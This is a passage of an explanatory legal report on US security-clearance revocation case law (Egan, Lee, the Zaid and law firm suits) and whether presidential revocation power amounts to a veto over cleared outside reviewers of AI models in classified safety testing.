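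Three recent appeals decisions described by the National Law Review show how the rule works in other kinds of dispute:

- **Fifth Circuit, 2024.** Dana Johnson said that the defence contractor Raytheon reported him for security violations and fired him because he had raised concerns about its work for the Navy. The court refused to examine most of his claims, because the Navy had found that he committed the violations. Judge Stephen Higginson dissented, arguing that *Egan* should not shield a private employer from a whistleblower's suit.
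- **Ninth Circuit, 2026.** Roman Gonzales, a security officer at an Energy Department site, lost a certificate of physical and medical fitness. The court allowed his disability discrimination suit, because the certificate had nothing to do with whether he could keep secrets.
- **Seventh Circuit, 2026.** Dored Shiba lost a job offer from the immigration service when his clearance did not arrive within a year, and blamed retaliation for earlier disability complaints. The court ruled against him. It held that *Egan* does not remove a court's power to hear a case but obliges the judge to treat the agency's decision as final, a distinction that made no difference to Shiba.

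Johnson's case matters for reviewers employed by a company or laboratory that does classified work. If a contractor reports a reviewer to the government over an unwelcome finding and the government then revokes her clearance, she may be unable to sue the contractor either.

### The intelligence officers' case, 2026

The Fourth Circuit has been more willing to act when an agency skips its own procedures. In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end diversity, equity and inclusion programmes and related positions. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence put officers who had been on temporary diversity assignments on paid leave. In February the officers were told to hand in their access badges within days, which they took to mean they were about to be fired, according to Law & Crime. They sued, and in March Judge Anthony Trenga issued a preliminary injunction, which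 stops an action while the lawsuit over it continues.

On 2 July 2026 a panel of the Fourth Circuit upheld the injunction by two votes to one. The case involved 19 officers, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Fourth Circuit prevents firing of 19 intelligence officers assigned to DEI programs* (2026). Judge Nicole Berner, joined by Judge Stephanie Thacker, wrote that the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process requires federal agencies to follow their own binding regulations. The agencies' rules let employees who lose their jobs in staff cuts seek reassignment and appeal internally. Berner held that those rights apply even when senior officials order the dismissals.

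The agencies argued that their directors have broad discretion to fire people. Berner replied that this did not matter, because the officers were claiming a right to a procedure, not to keep their jobs. The agencies also argued that they had not followed the regulation in the past, but she refused to let earlier breaches excuse later ones. The injunction requires the directors to notify the trial court before dismissing the officers, so that the judge can check that they have followed the rules.

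Judge Paul Niemeyer dissented. According to a brief summary in *Appeals Court Blocks Trump Administration From Firing 19 Intelligence Officers*, from the political newsletter The Coffman Chronicle, he argued that Congress had given the directors broad power to dismiss employees and that the injunction should be overturned, potentially by the Supreme Court.

In August the agencies asked all the Fourth Circuit's judges to rehear the case and let them fire the officers without the extra steps (Mealey's, *Intel Agencies Want 4th Circuit To Rehear Split Panel's DEIA Worker Firing*, 2026). The officers answered that a rehearing was pointless because the ruling applied to little beyond their own case (Foretek, *CIA Officers Urge 4th Circ. To Reject DEI Firings Rehearing*, 2026). On 3 November the court refused, with all but one of the judges voting against a rehearing (Varona, *4th Circ. Keeps CIA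 Officers' Appeal Rights In DEI Firing Suit*, 2026). The government normally has 90 days from such a refusal to ask the Supreme Court to take a case, so its deadline would be 1 February 2027.

The officers were contesting dismissals, and the judges enforced an employment regulation. A person who had lost a clearance would have to show that an agency broke a binding rule about clearances, and Executive Order 12968 expressly creates no enforceable rights. An agency's own regulation might bind it more firmly, a possibility the Fourth Circuit mentioned in *Mowery*. The Supreme Court also left room for such claims in *Webster*. It noted earlier decisions that let dismissed employees enforce agency regulations but did not rule on the CIA's regulations.

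Suppose the microbiologist loses her clearance, and the sponsoring agency skipped the written explanation that its regulations require. A court in Virginia might order the agency to provide the explanation and hear her reply. The court would not decide whether her report on the developer's model was the real reason, and the agency could complete the missing steps and revoke her clearance again. The agency head could also invoke a security exception to avoid the procedure. Still, a written explanation would commit the agency to a reason, which could help her persuade Congress or the press that it was a pretext.

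### How each kind of claim fares

People who sue federal agencies can often choose to file where they live, where the agency is based or where the events happened. Circuits differ, so this choice can decide a case. In the table, "barred" means that judges will dismiss the claim without deciding whether it is true. "Undecided" means that the cases described above did not settle the point.

| Court | Merits of the risk judgment | Retaliation for speech | Discrimination | Denial of procedure |
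|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | Barred before the Merit Systems Protection Board (*Egan*) | Undecided for clearances | Undecided for clearances; a dismissed CIA employee could bring constitutional claims (*Webster*) | Allowed if neither the president nor Congress authorised the procedure (*Greene*) |
| D.C. Circuit | Barred | Barred (*Lee*) | Barred, under Title VII and the Constitution (*Ryan*, *Lee*) | Challenges to how agencies gather information allowed (*Greenberg*); a claim that an agency broke its own clearance rules undecided |
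| Third Circuit | Barred | Allowed in principle, but the physicist could not prove motive without the merits (*El-Ganayni*) | Undecided | Heard, but the physicist lost after the department invoked a security exception (*El-Ganayni*) |
| Fourth Circuit | Barred | Undecided under the Constitution | Barred under Title VII (*Mowery*) | Possible if an agency broke a specific binding rule (*Mowery*); enforced for dismissals in 2026 |
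| Fifth Circuit | Barred | Whistleblower's claim against a contractor barred where it would question the government's findings (*Johnson*) | Undecided | Undecided |
| Seventh Circuit | Barred, as a rule of deference | Undecided; retaliation for disability complaints barred (*Shiba*) | Undecided | Undecided |
| Eleventh Circuit | Barred | Barred by a Florida trial court applying *Hill* (*Reilly*) | Undecided in *Reilly*, but *Hill* would probably bar it | Barred at every stage of a clearance case (*Hill*, *Reilly*) |

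## What happened when people targeted in 2025 sued?

Mark Zaid and four law firms sued over the clearances they lost in 2025, and all five won in the federal trial court in Washington. The government appealed, and the D.C. Circuit heard the cases on 14 May 2026. As of 4 December 2026, there was no sign of a decision. The main question is whether *Lee v. Garland* protects a president who orders revocations himself and skips the usual procedure. Under *Lee*, courts cannot review an agency's reasons for distrusting someone, but in that case the FBI had investigated the officer and heard his appeal.

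### Mark Zaid's lawsuit

Zaid needed his clearance more than most of the people named in the March 2025 memorandum because he represents intelligence officers, soldiers and whistleblowers, and often cannot read their files without one. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he had held a clearance for more than two decades. After the agencies revoked it, they would not let him see a whistleblower complaint he had helped a client file, and he turned away new clients. One client, whose case concerned the unexplained illnesses that officials call anomalous health incidents, testified that he trusted no other lawyer with both experience of such cases and authorised access.

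Zaid sued the White House, the Defense Department, the CIA and other agencies on 5 May 2025, and asked for a preliminary injunction on 21 May. The government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that courts cannot review a president's decision to revoke a clearance and cannot issue injunctions against a president, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*.

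Judge Amir Ali, a Biden appointee, heard both requests on 27 June. According to Law360's *ZAID v. EXECUTIVE OFFICE OF THE PRESIDENT et al*, he asked the government's lawyer about a hypothetical president who stripped lawyers of their clearances for being Catholic. The government acknowledged at the hearing that the agencies had revoked Zaid's clearance without any individual process. On 23 December, Ali granted the injunction and refused to dismiss the case.

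### How Ali distinguished Lee

As a trial judge in Washington, Ali had to follow *Lee*. He accepted that he could not decide whether Zaid was a security risk or whether an agency had judged the risk correctly. But he held that Zaid was instead asking whether the government could lawfully deny him the assessment that other clearance holders receive. No official had made a judgment about Zaid for a court to second-guess.

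Ali took this distinction between a decision and the method of reaching it from two earlier D.C. Circuit rulings:

- ***National Federation of Federal Employees v. Greenberg* (1993).** This was the challenge to questions on clearance forms. Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that even if a president had unlimited power to choose who sees secrets, the government still could not search employees' homes at random without warrants to help him choose.
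- ***Rattigan v. Holder* (2012).** An FBI employee alleged that colleagues had started a review of his clearance by knowingly reporting false information. The court held that *Egan* protects the judgments of trained security staff, but not everything other employees do to set a review in motion.

The government had left both cases out of its main briefs, and in its reply brief it tried to limit them to their facts. He also quoted the government's 1987 brief in *Egan*, in which it accepted that the Merit Systems Protection Board could find a clearance decision invalid if the agency had denied the employee the notice, reasons and chance to respond that its regulations guaranteed.

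Government lawyers also argued that the memorandum was itself an individual national security assessment. Ali rejected this as well. No agency had assessed Zaid, and the memorandum did not mention national security. Trump had written only that access for the people he named was no longer in the "national interest", a phrase Ali considered much broader and vaguer than "national security".

The distinction works best for Zaid's claim that he received no procedure. It is harder to apply to his retaliation claim, which depends on why the government acted. In *Lee*, the court treated motive as part of the substance of a clearance decision and therefore barred the FBI officer's free speech claim. Ali answered that Lee had challenged the basis for his agency's decision, whereas Zaid was challenging the choice to skip such a decision altogether. The government could reply that a president who chooses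 whose clearance to revoke has also made a decision, and that if judges cannot question an adjudicator's motives, they have even less authority to question the president's.

Under Ali's reading, a government that wants to punish a critic is also better off following formal procedure. If an agency opens a file, sends a statement of reasons and hears an appeal, courts will probably let the outcome stand under *Lee*, whatever the real motive was. Zaid could sue because the White House had done none of this.

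### Why Zaid was likely to win

A judge grants a preliminary injunction only if the person suing is likely to win the case and would otherwise suffer harm that a later ruling could not repair. Ali found that Zaid would probably win on three constitutional grounds.

The first was retaliation for speech. Zaid had to show that the Constitution protected what he did, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from doing it again, and that he was punished because of it. The government did not seriously dispute the first two points. On the third, Ali relied on evidence that few clearance holders would have. In 2019 Trump had shown Zaid's photograph at a rally, called him a "sleazeball" for representing the whistleblower in the Ukraine affair, and later suggested suing him for treason. In February 2025 Zaid sued on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the Capitol attack, and four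 days later a news outlet reported that Trump planned to revoke his clearance. Ali found that Zaid's work for such clients was the only reason for the revocation. He rejected the government's suggestion that Trump might have been protecting classified information, because nothing in the memorandum supported it.

The second ground was due process. In the D.C. Circuit nobody has a property right in a clearance, but the government may owe a person a hearing if it both shuts them out of their profession and damages their reputation. Ali found that Zaid could no longer practise much of national security law. He accepted that a revocation does not stigmatise anyone by itself, but he pointed to Trump's insults and to a press release from Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. Gabbard had agreed in an interview that the revocations were "fun", and her press release accused the people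 losing their clearances of having "abused public trust for political purposes".

The third ground, the right to choose a lawyer, belonged to Zaid's clients, and he could raise it for them.

An AI reviewer would have a weaker case on at least two of these grounds. The microbiologist has no clients with a right to counsel. If she kept her university post, she would struggle to show that the government had closed off her profession. A revocation letter without public accusations might not count as damaging her reputation. She would have to rely mainly on the First Amendment, and retaliation could be hard to prove because few officials are likely to say publicly that they dislike a safety report. An evaluator who does only classified testing would have a better due process claim, especially if a spokesperson accused her of leaking.

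### What the injunction covers

Zaid had asked Ali to order the government to restore his clearance "immediately and fully". Ali's narrower order barred the agencies from giving effect to revocations or refusals of access that they had made under the memorandum. It left them free to suspend or revoke Zaid's clearance for independent reasons, provided they followed ordinary agency process and the law.

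The injunction protects only Zaid. Ali wrote that he had relied on evidence specific to Zaid, such as his lost clients and the attacks on his reputation. The other people in the memorandum could cite the opinion in their own suits, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges.

The government appealed on 6 January 2026. The next day it told Ali that it would obey the injunction during the appeal, but Law360 reports that it left open the possibility that intelligence agencies would revoke the clearance again for new reasons. The injunction took effect on 13 January, nearly ten months after the memorandum. Zaid specializes in this kind of case, had several lawyers and faced a government that admitted skipping the procedure, but he still lost most of a year of classified work.

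Ali also let Zaid's other claims continue without deciding whether they would succeed. One, which could matter to anyone whose clearance a president personally revokes, alleged that the agencies had broken the executive orders and regulations that entitle people to reasons and a chance to reply. Government lawyers answered that those rules do not apply to the president's own decisions and that the memorandum overrode them. But Trump had directed the agencies to act "consistent with existing law", and Ali counted the procedural rules as existing law.

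A president could avoid that problem by stating in the next memorandum that he is setting the procedures aside. The government can also point out that Executive Order 12968 says it creates no enforceable rights. Zaid's constitutional claims matter more partly because neither response would defeat them.

Another surviving claim rests on the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, laws that punish named people without a trial. The government argued that the ban applies only to legislatures. Ali thought it unlikely that the framers would have denied Congress this power but left it to the president, although he noted that most such cases have involved legislatures and that the Supreme Court has not settled the point.

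### The four law firms

Trump's orders against Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey covered building access and government contracts as well as clearances. He issued them between 6 March and 9 April 2025, the last on the same day as the memorandum against Chris Krebs.

Four judges, appointed by presidents of both parties, ruled on the orders separately. Barack Obama appointed Beryl Howell, George W. Bush appointed John Bates and Richard Leon, and Joe Biden appointed Loren AliKhan. Each found that Trump had violated the First Amendment by punishing a firm for its clients, its lawyers or its views, and blocked the government from enforcing the order.

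The judges had to decide whether the contract and building provisions unlawfully punished the firms. For the clearance suspensions, they first had to decide whether they could rule at all under *Egan* and *Lee*. The firms seem to have seen the suspensions as the harder part to challenge. When Perkins Coie asked for emergency relief in March 2025, it did not ask Howell to block the clearance suspensions, and her temporary order did not cover them. She blocked them in her final ruling in May.

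The dates in the table come from a brief by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public interest law group, and the reasoning comes from the passages that Ali quoted or summarised.

| Firm | What Trump held against it | Judge and date | Why the judge could review the clearance suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | Work for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign | Howell, 2 May 2025 | Trump had applied a discriminatory policy to a group, and the government did not claim that national security had motivated it |
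| Jenner & Block | Rehiring Andrew Weissmann after his work on the Russia investigation | Bates, 23 May 2025 | Judges cannot review the merits of one person's clearance, but can hear constitutional claims about the revocation process |
| WilmerHale | Employing Robert Mueller, who led that investigation, and members of his team | Leon, 27 May 2025 | The firm was challenging the president's lack of process, and the phrase "national interest" does not earn unlimited deference |
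| Susman Godfrey | Election litigation | AliKhan, 27 June 2025 | *Lee* does not cover a blanket revocation that has nothing to do with national security |

The four explanations overlap, but their differences could matter on appeal. Howell and AliKhan emphasised that Trump had acted against whole groups of employees, which makes it hard to believe that anyone had judged each of them a risk. That reasoning fits an order against everyone at an AI evaluator better than one against a single named scientist. Bates and Leon, like Ali later, focused on the missing procedure, an argument that an individual can make as easily as a firm.

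Howell also pointed out that in every case the government relied on, expert examiners had considered findings about the individual. Neither she nor her colleagues had to decide what would happen if an agency hurriedly reviewed each lawyer and reached the result the president wanted.

Judges Howell, Leon and AliKhan held that the "national interest" standard was unconstitutionally vague. Leon observed that lawyers would have to guess which causes the president personally disliked and then avoid them. A safety reviewer would face the same guesswork if a president revoked a colleague's clearance in the "national interest", because she could not tell which finding about which company had caused the revocation.

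### How the appeals reached one panel

The government appealed the Perkins Coie ruling in July 2025 and the other three rulings later. In October, while Zaid was waiting for a decision, the government told Ali that Zaid's case raised substantially the same issues as those appeals. But it made slow progress on the appeals and nearly abandoned them in March 2026.

On the night of Monday 2 March, the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit that both sides wanted to end the four cases, according to *Trump administration drops suits against law firms with ties to Democrats* (Polantz, 2026). The department changed its mind on Tuesday, and on Friday it filed its arguments defending the orders, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*. In a one-page order, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* (2026), the appeals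 court let the department withdraw the request to dismiss.

If the department had dropped the cases, the four rulings would have become final, but only for those four firms. The D.C. Circuit could have reviewed the judges' reasoning only through Zaid's appeal, and a later president could have tried similar orders against other organisations. Because the department reversed course, the firms lost a certain victory, but the court could now give a binding answer that applies to everyone else too.

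The court consolidated the firms' four appeals. It kept Zaid's separate but scheduled it for the same day before the same three judges, according to the front matter of WilmerHale (2026), the firm's own brief. The judges can therefore decide the two disputes differently.

The panel consisted of Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan and Judge Cornelia Pillard, both Obama appointees, and Judge Neomi Rao, a Trump appointee. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Trump Official, Obama Picks to Decide Big Law Orders Case* notes that Pillard and Rao had already disagreed over presidential power in 2025, when Pillard voted to temporarily return Rebecca Slaughter to the Federal Trade Commission after Trump fired her, and Rao dissented. That case was about removing an official rather than secrets, so it is only a rough guide to how they will vote here.

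### The argument of 14 May 2026

The court had scheduled 40 minutes, but the argument took about two hours, much of it on clearances, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. Abhishek Kambli, a Justice Department lawyer, told the judges that the trial courts had blocked orders whose content they disliked. He said Trump was "not beneath the law" and was entitled to the benefit of the precedents on clearances, as reported in the Associated Press' *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump’s sanctions against them* (2026).

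Pillard asked Kambli to imagine a Democratic president who decided that representing Republicans was a threat to national security and immediately revoked the clearance of every lawyer who did so. Kambli agreed that no court could review the decision. He said the remedies were impeachment, elections and legislation, according to Law&Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. Law360 reports that he took the same position on revocations based on race or religion, and on a president who revoked a clearance because its holder had refused to pay him a $1 million bribe.

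These answers were extreme but consistent. Once a lawyer concedes that one motive makes a revocation reviewable, judges have to examine motives to look for it, and they could do the same for retaliation. Kambli's answer on discrimination also had more legal support than it may seem, since *Lee* had already barred one officer's claim that the FBI revoked his clearance because of his Chinese ancestry. In the bribe example, his position would leave the victim to rely on other remedies. Voters and members of Congress can punish a president for soliciting a bribe only if they find out about it, and prosecutors could still charge the people involved, but none of this would restore her clearance.

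Paul Clement, Solicitor General under George W. Bush, argued for the firms that lawyers cannot represent clients zealously while "walking on eggshells" for fear of reprisals. All three judges asked about the trial courts' decision to restore the clearances as well as block the orders. Even if the firms are right about retaliation, a judge who orders the government to restore someone's access comes close to deciding who may see secrets. The panel could avoid this problem by requiring the agencies to do a proper assessment and leaving the result to them.

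Abbe Lowell, who argued for Zaid, spent much of his time answering Rao's questions about whether the court could hear the case. Srinivasan asked how it differed from clearance disputes that courts refuse to consider. Lowell replied that Zaid had received no notice, investigation, interview or appeal, and that nobody had decided the merits of his clearance. In the earlier cases an agency had begun the process and might eventually have involved the president, whereas here the president had decided first and the agencies had carried out his decision, according to Law&Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*.

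Srinivasan asked whether this argument belonged to the free speech claim or the due process claim. Lowell said it came before both, because it got Zaid through "the front door of the courthouse". The distinction may affect how much Zaid wins. If only his due process claim can go forward, the agencies might satisfy the court by giving him a hearing, whereas a successful free speech claim would bar them from revoking his clearance in retaliation for his speech, even after a hearing.

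### What each outcome would leave standing

Only the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court can overrule *Lee*, so the three-judge panel has to decide what *Lee* covers.

If they adopt Ali's reasoning, people who lose their clearances without any individual assessment will be able to sue in Washington, where most federal agencies have their headquarters. This would help the others named in the March 2025 memorandum, who, as far as is known, received no assessment. It would not help someone an agency put through the normal procedure for a bad reason. The agencies could also start a new review of Zaid, which Ali expressly allowed.

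Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary who said in August that he would sue, would have a less certain case. The Pentagon had accused him of disclosing classified information, which is a security reason, so he could not argue, as Zaid did, that the government had never claimed one. He would have to show that nobody had properly assessed the accusation. If the Pentagon produced a file containing even a brief judgment by an official, *Lee* might bar the case.

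A second possibility is that the firms win and Zaid loses. The judges could hold that courts may review a policy that revokes the clearances of a whole category of people, but not a decision about one named person. Judge David Tatel suggested part of this distinction in 2017, when he wrote that *Egan* would not stop a clearance holder from challenging a policy of treating Muslims or naturalised citizens differently. The result would be odd, since a president could then revoke critics' clearances one at a time but not as a group. Also, if a president revoked a scientist's clearance and suspended those of everyone else at her laboratory, her colleagues could sue but she could not.

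The judges could instead keep the injunctions against the contract and building provisions of the orders against the firms, but lift them for the clearance provisions. The firms would survive this, because most of their work does not involve classified information. A small evaluator that does mostly classified testing would gain little from keeping its contracts if its staff could no longer do the work.

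The government would gain the most if the panel accepted Kambli's position in full. The injunction protecting Zaid would end, the March 2025 memorandum would apply to him again, and nobody could sue in Washington to challenge a president's motive for a revocation. Judges in other circuits would not have to follow the ruling. The Fourth Circuit has not decided whether a clearance holder can sue over retaliation for speech, so someone who lives or works in Virginia or Maryland might still sue there.

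The American Bar Association's related suit, *American Bar Association v. Executive Office of the President*, will continue in any case. It challenges what the association describes as a general policy of intimidating law firms. On 31 March 2026 Ali refused to dismiss the suit, finding that the association had described specific, coordinated actions with nearly identical sanctions (Petrillo, Vandergriff and Ligon, 2025). The case is at an early stage, but it suggests that a professional body may be able to sue for members who fear being next, even if the president has not yet named them.

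*White House Ordered To Provide Docs On BigLaw Deals* (Knezevich, 2026) reports that in November a federal judge in Washington ordered the White House to hand over communications and records about the law firm orders and the agreements some firms made. Those records may help explain why Trump chose particular firms, but they will be of little use against the clearance provisions if the D.C. Circuit decides that his reasons do not matter.

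Whoever loses can ask the full court to rehear the case or go to the Supreme Court, which has left the retaliation question open. Simson (2026) reports in *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* that Clement said on 19 November he could envision the administration taking the firms' cases to the Supreme Court, particularly if the panel splits.

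## Does the power to revoke amount to a veto over who judges AI developers?

The power to revoke gives a president a veto over outside reviewers of the government's classified AI tests, but not over most other reviewers of AI developers, who rely on company material they can read without a clearance. The classified tests cover fewer subjects, but they include nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, where a wrong judgment could do great harm.

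### Four conditions for a veto

A president who revokes a reviewer's clearance blocks that person, but someone else may still do the review. He controls the judgment itself only if four conditions hold:

1. **The review needs classified access.** Otherwise the reviewer can carry on without a clearance.
2. **No uncleared reviewer can substitute.** If someone without a clearance can answer the same question by another method, the public loses one reviewer but still gets the finding.
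3. **The removal takes effect before any remedy.** If a court or an appeal panel restored her access within days, she could still finish.
4. **The executive influences the replacement.** Removing a critic only prevents an unwelcome finding. To get a welcome one, officials also need a say in who comes next.

In the table, a route gets a "yes" if it meets all four conditions, a "partly" if it needs classified access but uncleared reviewers can do some of the same work, and a "no" if it needs no classified access.

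| Route | Needs classified access? | Could uncleared reviewers substitute? | Could a remedy come in time? | Does the executive influence the replacement? | Veto? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators and auditors whom the developer hires | No | Yes | None needed | No, as far as is known | No |
| Unclassified testing at CAISSI | No | Yes, if the developer gives them the model | None needed | Yes | No |
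| Classified testing at CAISSI | Yes | For some questions | No | Yes | Partly |
| NSA assessment under Executive Order 14409 | Yes | Not to check the NSA's decision | No | Yes | Yes, if the NSA uses outsiders |
| Nuclear testing with the NNSA | Yes | Mostly not | No | Yes | Yes |
| Early access for trusted partners | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Yes, together with the developer | Unclear |

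The second condition depends on the question the reviewer is trying to answer. An uncleared specialist can test whether a model breaks into a practice network and may conclude that it is dangerous, but she cannot tell whether the NSA correctly judged the model against its secret threshold. In biology, SecureBio tests models under contract with developers, so it could do part of the microbiologist's work for CAISSI, though not the part that draws on classified knowledge of weapons. A cleared reviewer is hardest to replace in nuclear testing because so much of the relevant science is Restricted Data.

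There are few possible substitutes for a reviewer who loses clearance. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, a nonprofit that has campaigned for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Even fewer must have cleared US staff.

The NSA has not disclosed whether it uses outside reviewers. If it doesn't, a president would not need to revoke anyone's clearance, because the executive alone already decides who judges a model's cyber capabilities.

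### A panel of ten reviewers

Many reviews would mix classified and unclassified work. Suppose a panel of ten reviewers examines a new model before release. All ten can read the developer's material, and four also hold clearances and run the classified tests. Each of those tests needs two people to score the model's answers separately and a third to settle their disagreements.

If the president revokes one clearance, three cleared reviewers remain and the tests continue. If he revokes a second, the tests stop, so revoking the clearances of a fifth of the panel ends all of its classified work. In general, a panel with *c* cleared members whose tests need *m* of them loses those tests after *c* − *m* + 1 revocations, which here is 4 − 3 + 1 = 2.

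The government might not need four separate revocations. An order like the one against Krebs's employer would suspend all four clearances at once. According to the National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors*, revoking a company officer's clearance could also jeopardise the company's eligibility for cleared work. If the panel belonged to a small organisation whose director was one of the four, revoking the director's clearance might be enough.

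All ten reviewers, including the two who lost their clearances, can still read incident records, examine the safeguards and test whether the model deceives users, as long as the developer lets them.

Their final report can give the results of that work. It can also state that two members lost their clearances, when they lost them, and that the panel did not complete the classified tests. It cannot state whether the model passed those tests. Even if the panel had finished some of them, the results would stay classified unless the government agreed to release them.

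The revocations therefore affect favourable and unfavourable conclusions differently. One serious failure is enough to justify a warning, so the panel can still advise against release unless the evidence of that failure is classified. For example, it can report that the safeguards let an ordinary user obtain dangerous instructions. But it can no longer conclude that the model is safe overall, because that would also require the classified tests.

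A president could not get an approving report from this panel by revoking clearances. He would need new cleared reviewers who were willing to approve the model, so the fourth condition matters even after the tests have stopped. However, the developer could quote the panel's favourable findings without mentioning the missing tests, and many readers would not know that the panel had planned them.

### How long a remedy takes

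On 21 March 2025, Trump signed the memorandum that ended Mark Zaid's access. Counting from the next day, Zaid waited 297 days for his injunction to take effect on 13 January 2026. Pre-release reviews of AI models are far shorter. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, spread over six calendar days.

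| Period | Calendar days | How many would fit into Zaid's 297 days |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's time with GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 49 |
| Notice that evaluators often get, at the longer end | 14 | 21 |
| Minimum that an independent evaluation often needs under AEF-1 (20 business days) | about 28 | 10 |
| Maximum early government access under the voluntary framework | 30 | 9 |

Zaid caused some of his own delay by not asking for an injunction until 21 May 2025. A reviewer who asked for one on the day she lost access would still wait 237 days if her case moved at the same pace. Perkins Coie, the first of the law firms to win, waited 57 days after Trump's order against it for a ruling that covered its lawyers' clearances. That is quick for a lawsuit but about four times as long as the longer notice period Kasten described.

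A judge can issue a temporary order within days, but a judge in Washington would first have to decide whether *Lee v. Garland* allows the case. Appeals within an agency are no quicker. The software engineer described earlier waited 266 days for a decision.

Replacing the reviewer also takes too long unless the new person already has a clearance, because vetting someone for Top Secret usually takes months. An organisation usually needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance, to do classified work. Anthropic's took 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

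Even a late court victory could let the reviewer work on the next model, and it might make officials hesitate before removing someone else. But the developer would have released the first model months earlier without her findings, unless it chose to wait. No federal law requires a developer to wait for an outside reviewer.

### Refusing, revoking and threatening

An official could keep a critic away from classified tests without revoking her clearance, either by refusing to grant her one at the start or by threatening to take it away.

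The easiest way for an agency to refuse a scientist is never to sponsor her for a clearance. Executive Order 12968 gives applicants reasons and an appeal after a formal denial, but a scientist who was never sponsored has no decision to appeal and may not know that anyone considered her. Agencies can also stop processing an application without formally denying it, and the *Mowery* ruling suggests that a court may still decline to review what happened. To outsiders, an application that an official is holding up can look the same as one in a long queue.

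Revocation is more visible. The reviewer knows she has lost access, her employer has to be told, and agencies record the decision in shared databases. She can go to the press, as several people on Tulsi Gabbard's list did.

A threat can succeed without leaving any official record. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met executives of Anthropic, which was refusing to let the military use its AI model Claude for certain purposes. He told them that unless they gave way by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of military work. The court record contains a detailed account of the meeting because Anthropic sued and its head of policy described the conversation in terms the government did not dispute.

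A reviewer who gave in to such a threat would have no reason to sue, so there would be no court record. People who do sue usually struggle to prove why officials acted. Paul Clement, who argued for the four law firms, told the appeals court that most retaliation cases depend on "speculation or extensive discovery", according to The Daily Record's *US appeals court questions Trump’s push to punish major law firms* (2026). Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence. He said the orders against the firms were unusual because they made Trump's motives plain.

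Refusal at the start is the easiest of the three to hide, because only officials need to know about it, while a threat is also known to at least one person outside the government, the person threatened. But a threat may mislead readers more. If an agency never sponsors a critic, her name does not appear on the report, and an attentive reader might notice that the panel contains no known critics. If an official threatens a reviewer and she softens her conclusions, the panel stays the same, and readers may trust the report because of her reputation.

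### The case for presidential discretion

There are good arguments for leaving clearances to the president even if he sometimes abuses the power.

If a reviewer gives weapons data to a foreign government, voters and Congress will blame the president, not the judge who kept her in place. In a brief filed in February 2026, Justice Department lawyers argued that the Constitution gives clearance decisions to the executive branch, that nobody has a legal right to a clearance, and that courts have no standards for judging predictions about who can be trusted (described in *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored*, Washington Examiner, 2026).

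Wrongly keeping a spy can also do more harm than wrongly removing a reviewer, because a removal delays or weakens a report, while exposed information can't be made secret again. If reviewers kept their access until a court ruled, a delay as long as Zaid's would let a dangerous one go on reading secrets for 297 days.

This is a strong argument for letting officials cut off access at once, but it does not explain why they should never have to give a reason afterwards. Voters cannot hold a president to account for a revocation if all they know is that someone's access was "no longer in the national interest". Even some supporters of broad executive power accept a role for judges. Joel Thayer is a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in Anthropic's Washington case. In the institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he agreed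 that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security", although he thought the California judge who ruled for Anthropic had given too little weight to the military's needs.

**Reviewers can leak or have conflicts of interest.** A cleared reviewer might see both weapons information and a developer's trade secrets. METR has disclosed that some of the people who worked directly on one of its evaluations have close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that its shared research centre also hosts some AI company staff. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. An official who learned that a reviewer's partner worked for a rival developer would have a fair reason to worry.

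The adjudicative guidelines already cover leaks. A conflict of interest involving one company usually calls for taking the reviewer off that company's case, not for revoking her clearance. Friendships with company staff are more likely to make a reviewer lenient than harsh, so an administration that cared mainly about conflicts would remove at least as many friendly reviewers as critical ones. Agencies don't publish the figures needed to check this.

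Classified threat data improves AI safety tests. The NNSA's list of warning signs helped Anthropic build a classifier for nuclear misuse, and the NNSA could share the list because it controlled who saw the underlying weapons data. If Congress or the courts made it hard to remove outside reviewers, agencies might rely on their own staff instead, so protecting outside reviewers could leave fewer of them with any access.

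Revoking a reviewer's clearance because of her conclusions protects no secrets, so a rule against doing so need not put any at risk. But to enforce the rule, someone would have to examine the agency's motives, and some agencies might dislike this enough to share less. This is the hardest objection to answer, and nobody appears to have tested how agencies would respond.

**Developers can exclude reviewers too.** Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. Developers come close to passing the four-condition test, so if anyone has a veto over most outside review today, they do. Before release, a reviewer needs the developer's permission to see the model, no one else can step in without that permission, a court is unlikely to restore the reviewer's access in time, and the developer picks the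 replacement.

That makes the president's power less important by comparison, but it does not justify using that power against critics. A reviewer of classified tests may need to be acceptable to both the developer and the government, so either could exclude her. A developer that drops a reviewer cannot stop its competitors from hiring her, and she can usually test the public version of the model after release. A revocation can shut her out more widely because it can apply at every agency, and classified results do not become public when the model is released.

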